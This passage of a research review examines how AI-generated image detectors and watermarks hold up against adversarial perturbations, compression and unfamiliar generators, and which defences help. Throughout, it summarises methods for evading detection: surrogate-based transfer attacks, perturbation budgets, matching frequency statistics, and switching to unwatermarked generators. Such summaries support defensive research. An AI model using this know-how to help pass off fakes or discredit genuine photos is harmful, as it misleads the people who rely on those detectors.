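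These numbers are not comparable with those of Mamede and colleagues, who use "attack success rate" to mean the share of fakes that get through. In *RAID* it means the relative fall in AUROC. Its attack also perturbs real images, pushing them towards "fake", which lowers AUROC further than altering the fakes alone would. The larger budgets visibly damage the picture, so Eddoubi and colleagues don't describe their perturbations as imperceptible. They present the benchmark as a test that can show a detector is not robust but can't show that it is, because a detector that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it.

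Detectors based on reconstruction error, which measure how accurately a generative model can rebuild an image, are also vulnerable. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) reduced the accuracy of three of them to nearly 0% with full access at 8/255, and to about 50%, the level of guessing, through surrogates. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) generally needed only 3/255 or 4/255 to bring three such detectors to an AUROC of 0.5 or below.

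### After compression, and on a commercial detector

The *RAID* images are stored without loss, whereas a picture on social media has usually been shrunk and recompressed, which might destroy a perturbation before the picture reaches a detector. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested that possibility in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, using four detectors and 1,500 images, half of them real. They perturbed both the real and the generated images with ε = 8/255. They presented a revised version of the paper at the security conference DIMVA in July 2026.

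They simulated the processing, since uploading the images to real platforms would have broken the terms of service. Medium degradation, which they consider typical of social media, reduced the image to 75% of its size and applied fairly strong JPEG compression. High degradation combined blur, a reduction to half size, much heavier compression and added noise. The average AUROCs were:

| Attack | No degradation | Medium | High |
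|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| One surrogate | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Three surrogates, with random resizing during the attack | 0.00–0.02 | 0.02–0.09 | 0.28–0.44 |

The last row gives ranges because the paper contains two conflicting sets of results for this attack. In both, medium degradation barely weakens the attack. High degradation weakens it considerably, but it also weakens the detectors, which then reach only 0.67 on unattacked images. Compression offers some protection against the simpler attack. In one pairing of CLIP-based detectors, an attack using a single surrogate cut the target's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.18, and medium degradation raised it to 0.62.

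All four detectors were trained on the same set of Stable Diffusion images. Given what Mamede and colleagues found about shared training data, this probably made attacks transfer more easily than they would to a detector trained on private data.

Mavali and colleagues tested the commercial detector Hive, whose training data and design are not public. They computed perturbations against all four of their detectors and submitted 200 images through Hive's free web interface. Hive's average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87 at ε = 4/255 and to 0.77 at 8/255. The academic detectors fell much further, but Hive's drop matters in practice because, with the false positive rate held at 5%, the share of fakes it caught fell from 99% to 30% at ε = 8/255. The company confirmed the results.

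The sample was small, and the perturbations did not always help fakes evade detection. On one of the two datasets, made up of high-resolution images that people find hard to tell from photographs, the attack mostly produced false alarms. Doubling the perturbation limit from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered Hive's accuracy on real images from 82% to 69%, but raised its accuracy on fakes from 72% to 82%. Mavali and colleagues suggest that the stronger perturbation itself looked like a trace of AI generation. The larger limit would therefore have helped an attacker discredit a genuine photograph, but not pass off a fake.

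## Defences, unfamiliar generators and the choice between classifiers and watermarks

Adversarial training is the most common defence against computed changes. At each training step, the developer attacks the current version of the detector, then trains it to label the altered images correctly. The detector gradually relies less on features that a small change can reverse.

The main drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation, because the developer has to repeat the attack throughout training. With an attack of ten gradient steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. Guo and colleagues left adversarial training out of their benchmark for this reason, and they note that small changes still fool detectors trained this way, though the changes must be larger than before. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images, a trade-off similar to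 the one in Theorem 2.

### Adversarial training on familiar and unfamiliar faces

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested a less computationally demanding version of adversarial training on five detectors of manipulated faces. They generated a set of attacked images, made these a fifth of the training data, and retrained each detector from scratch. They used three attacks, all with ε = 9/255. FGSM takes a single gradient step, PGD takes several, and FPBA also targets the frequency patterns that some detectors rely on.

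All the detectors were trained on FaceForensics++. Serrano and colleagues tested them by attacking other images from that dataset and images from Celeb-DF-V2, whose face swaps were made with a different method. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over the detectors and attacks. "Same design" means the surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

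| Attacked images in training | FaceForensics++, same design | FaceForensics++, other design | Celeb-DF-V2, same design | Celeb-DF-V2, other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| Three attacks, computed on the same design | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| Three attacks, computed on all five designs | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| FPBA only, computed on all five designs | 32.2 | 25.9 | 49.5 | 48.9 |

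The defence worked very well on familiar images, and training with surrogates of all five designs made it work against other designs too. Most of the benefit disappeared on Celeb-DF-V2, where several kinds of adversarial training made the detectors slightly worse. Training on FGSM alone was the worst, raising the error rate from 53% to 66% when the surrogate had the same design as the detector.

Serrano and colleagues present the Celeb-DF-V2 results as showing an attacker who lacks the defender's training data, but their surrogates had also trained on FaceForensics++, and only the attacked images came from elsewhere. The results therefore reflect the effect of unfamiliar images more than the effect of the attacker knowing less. The percentages also include images that a detector would have misclassified without any attack. There were probably many of these, since the undefended detectors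 had an average AUROC of only 0.80 on Celeb-DF-V2.

Serrano and colleagues computed every test perturbation on undefended detectors, so the attacker in this test did not know of the defence. The 1.1% also depends on the detectors having seen all three attacks in training. When Serrano and colleagues left one attack out of training and then tested with it, 30% to 36% of the attacked images fooled the detectors, even with familiar images and a surrogate of the same design.

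Accuracy on unaltered images hardly fell. AUROC on FaceForensics++ stayed between 0.94 and 0.96, and on Celeb-DF-V2 it rose by two or three points. Four-fifths of the training images were still unaltered, which may be why accuracy did not drop as it usually does.

### A robust feature extractor

Mavali and colleagues started from UnivFD, the detector design that Guo and colleagues call UnivCLIP. They replaced its CLIP network with RobustCLIP, which other researchers had already trained to produce stable features under attack, and then trained only the final layer. This avoids adversarially training the detector itself and takes little compute, and anyone with a CLIP-based detector could try it.

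They tested two versions of RobustCLIP, trained against perturbations of 2/255 and 4/255. On unaltered images, these had AUROCs of 0.883 and 0.844, compared with 0.914 for the original detector. Under the strongest attack, with ε = 8/255, the original's AUROC was almost zero. The defended versions' AUROCs were 0.605 and 0.722 in the paper's table, but 0.689 and 0.757 in its text. By either account the defence helps a lot, but the detector remains weak. According to the table, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the more robust version caught 30% of the attacked fakes, while the original caught 66% of unattacked fakes.

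Mavali and colleagues reused their earlier attacks and report none designed for the new feature extractor, RobustCLIP. An attacker who knew of the change could compute perturbations against RobustCLIP, and the 60-detector study found that shared pretraining makes attacks more likely to transfer. The scores with the defence in place therefore probably overstate its strength against an informed attacker. Mavali and colleagues present the defence only as a preliminary demonstration.

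### Frequency statistics

In *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, a USENIX Security paper, Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) defended against a different kind of attack. The attacker adjusts the image generator until its pictures look real to a surrogate classifier while still matching a text description. Because the attacker doesn't perturb the finished pictures, no added noise spoils them. The researchers tested seven recent detectors on images from this attack. Six classified between 49% and 66% of the images correctly, and the best, D³, reached 81.9%.

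Their defence relies on traces that such an attack tends not to remove. The generator makes these images by enlarging small grids of values, which leaves faint repeating patterns between pixels. In the frequency domain, these patterns appear as a few unusually large values. The mean and variance of the frequency values may look normal, but the kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are, can still reveal that the image is generated.

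Shahjahan and colleagues therefore gave the detectors the mean, variance, skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis. In D³, they also shuffled and rotated patches of the image so that the detector could not rely on the scene, and they added a branch that analyzes only the image's noise. They did not train on attacked images.

The modified D³ classified 97.15% of the same test set correctly. Its accuracy averaged 93.4% over all seven sets of attacked images, compared with 80.1% for the original. Shahjahan and colleagues also modified five weaker detectors, with uneven results. For one that already used frequencies, the most damaging attack reduced the share of fakes caught by 88% before the modification and by 10% after it. For another, Patch-Forensics, the reduction shrank only from 73% to 59%.

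Part of the improvement in D³ may have come from its training data. The modified version was trained on unattacked fakes from the same source as the attacked ones, whereas the original was tested as published. The training data is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because versions of the new detector that stopped at the mean, variance or skewness reached only 79% to 85%.

The defence did little against added perturbations. On the *RAID* images, D³'s average precision (a ranking score for which 1 is perfect) rose only from 0.857 to 0.873. Shahjahan and colleagues consider such attacks less threatening because they damage the picture. That is fair for *RAID*'s larger perturbations, but Carlini and Farid defeated a detector with changes of a single brightness step.

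In a preliminary experiment, Shahjahan and colleagues tested an attacker who knew of the defence and made the fakes match the kurtosis of real images. The share of fakes that one improved detector caught fell by about 30%. Under attacks that ignored the defence, it fell by 10% to 28%, depending on the surrogate. The defence therefore still helped against an attacker who knew of it, at least in this first test. Neither of the other two papers reports a comparable test.

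### Unaltered images from unfamiliar generators

Passive detectors can also fail without being attacked. A detector learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, and a new generator may leave different ones. Making a detector robust to perturbations doesn't solve this problem, and a detector that recognises many generators may still be easy to attack.

Guo and colleagues trained three passive detectors on each of their four datasets and tested them on the other three. Average accuracy was 29% lower than on the dataset used for training. In one pairing, UnivCLIP fell from 0.99 to 0.58, not much better than guessing. Each dataset combined a different generator with a different collection of photographs, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes lowered accuracy more.

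Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, AIGIBench, in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* They trained 11 detectors on images from two older generators, ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested them on 25 sets of images. The most accurate detector, SAFE, classified 79.9% of the images correctly. CLIPDetection, which uses CLIP features, caught the most fakes on average but raised far more false alarms.

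| Source of the fakes | SAFE: fakes caught | SAFE: false alarms | CLIPDetection: fakes caught | CLIPDetection: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 99.9% | 3.4% | 91.0% | 21.6% |
| DALL-E 3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 75.2% | 25.1% |
| SimSwap (face swaps) | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| Social media | 16.4% | 0.4% | 55.5% | 46.7% |
| Average of all 25 sets | 63.0% | 3.2% | 71.5% | 26.7% |

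A detector with an average accuracy of 80% can catch nearly every fake from one generator and almost none from another. A user who doesn't know where an image came from can't tell which case applies.

The social media result probably has more than one cause. Li and colleagues collected those fakes through hashtags such as #aiart, so the images came from many unknown generators, and the platforms may well have compressed them. Compression alone can defeat SAFE. When Li and colleagues applied fairly strong JPEG compression to their test images, the share of fakes SAFE caught fell from 63% to zero, while CLIPDetection still caught 33%.

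Training a detector on two old generators also severely limits it, and a company can collect far more varied data. Hive made no mistakes on the 200 unaltered images that Guo and colleagues gave it, perhaps because it had trained on similar ones. Still, detectors that people can download and use without retraining do no better than those in AIGIBench. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 2.6 million images from 291 generators. The best was 75.0% accurate and the worst 37.5%, and none worked well on everything.

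### What the error rates mean in use

Most benchmarks contain equal numbers of real and fake images. On a platform where fakes are rare, even a low false positive rate produces more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of 10,000 images are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images. It flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real images, so only about 15% of the flagged images are fake.

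Now suppose that someone attacks every fake and hides 64% of those the detector would have caught. That rate is close to the upper bound that the 60-detector study found for surrogates unlike the target. The detector then catches about 32 fakes and still raises 495 false alarms, so about 6% of the flagged images are fake. The number of fakes that pass as real rises from 10 to about 68.

Reducing false alarms makes a flag much more informative. If the same detector wrongly flagged only 0.5% of real images, about 65% of its flags would be correct without the attack and about 40% with it. But a stricter threshold usually makes the detector miss more fakes.

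If 1% of images were fake and error rates matched AIGIBench's social media results, about 29% of the images SAFE flagged would be fake, but it would miss five fakes in six. CLIPDetection would catch more than half of the fakes, but only 1.2% of the images it flagged would be fake, barely more than in a random sample. SAFE might therefore be useful for choosing images for a person to check, but CLIPDetection at this threshold would mostly waste that person's time, and neither could justify removing images automatically.

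### Watermarks as the alternative

In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, Saberi and colleagues call watermarking the more sensible choice, even though they broke several watermarks in the same paper. They conclude that designing a robust watermark is "challenging, but not necessarily impossible". A designer can choose how strong to make a watermark, whereas a classifier relies on whatever traces the generator leaves.

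Guo and colleagues directly compared watermarking with passive detection by classifiers in a 2026 paper at *Synthetic & Adversarial ForEnsics*, a workshop at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference. On unaltered images, the four watermark detectors had accuracies of 0.99 or 1.00. The best passive detector they trained, DE-FAKE, averaged 0.965, even though its test images came from the same sources as its training images.

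Compression widened the gap. At a JPEG quality setting of 40, DE-FAKE's accuracy fell to 0.88, while Smoothed StegaStamp's was still 1.00. Smoothed StegaStamp adds random noise to 100 copies of the image, tries to read the watermark in each, and uses the median result. A proof shows that no change below a certain total size can alter the method's verdict. The other watermarks were less reliable. At a quality setting of 20, Tree-Ring scored 0.88 and Stable Signature, a watermark from Meta, scored 0.72, compared with 0.99 for Smoothed StegaStamp.

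Guo and colleagues also ran black-box attacks that repeatedly query the detector. These could fool DE-FAKE with little visible damage, but had to badly degrade the image to fool Smoothed StegaStamp. Making a real photograph appear watermarked was especially hard. With full access to the detector, however, small perturbations defeated every detector they attacked. Removing Smoothed StegaStamp's watermark from every test image took a change only about three times as large as the one that made DE-FAKE miss every fake.

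Guo and colleagues did not test the attacks that did the most damage in Saberi and colleagues' paper, which were diffusion purification and perturbations computed on a surrogate model. Surrogate-based perturbations can defeat even ordinary StegaStamp if the perturbation budget is large enough. Guo and colleagues' results strongly favour watermarks over classifiers under ordinary image processing and query-based attacks, but they don't show how the two compare under transfer attacks.

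Saberi has since worked on two watermark designs that rely less on a single hidden signal. DREW, from 2024, traces an image back to a database of known originals. It divides the database into groups and embeds a different key in each group's images, with an error-correcting code to repair damaged bits. If the key is readable, DREW searches only the matching group for similar images. Otherwise it searches the whole database, which is harder.

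IConMark, from 2025, puts the watermark into the content of the picture. The generator adds recognisable objects or details from a chosen list, and a vision-language model or a person later checks how many of them appear. Small changes to the pixels don't remove a visible object, so an attacker would have to edit the scene. However, the user gets a somewhat different picture from the one requested. A real photograph may also contain some of the same objects by chance, so reliable detection requires several matches.

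None of these methods helps with images from generators that add no watermark, or with images made before their generator adopted one. Guo and colleagues point out that malicious users can also modify a public model to produce unmarked images. Someone who wants to evade a watermark detector may therefore be able to use a different generator instead of attacking the watermark.

To extend the illustrative example, suppose that half of the 100 fakes carry a watermark, and that the watermark detector finds all of those and wrongly flags one real image in 10,000. It would flag 50 fakes and about one real image, so about 98% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss the other 50 fakes. Finding a watermark is therefore strong evidence that an image is AI-generated, but its absence is only weak evidence that the image is real.

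Guo and colleagues recommend watermark detectors wherever both approaches are possible, and passive detectors for unmarked images. They advise training passive detectors on images from many generators and photographs from many sources, with common changes such as compression and blur applied.
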